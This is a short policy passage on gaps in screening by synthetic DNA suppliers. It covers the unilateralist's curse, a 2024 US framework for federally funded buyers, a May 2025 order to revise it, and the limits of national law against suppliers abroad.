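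The unilateralist's curse also applies to suppliers of synthetic DNA, because a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't check. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy from suppliers that screen. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen but did not bind private buyers. The May 2025 order on gain-of-function research directed officials to revise or replace that framework. A law covering every supplier and every maker of desktop synthesis machines would close the gap within one country, but suppliers abroad would be subject only to their own governments' rules.
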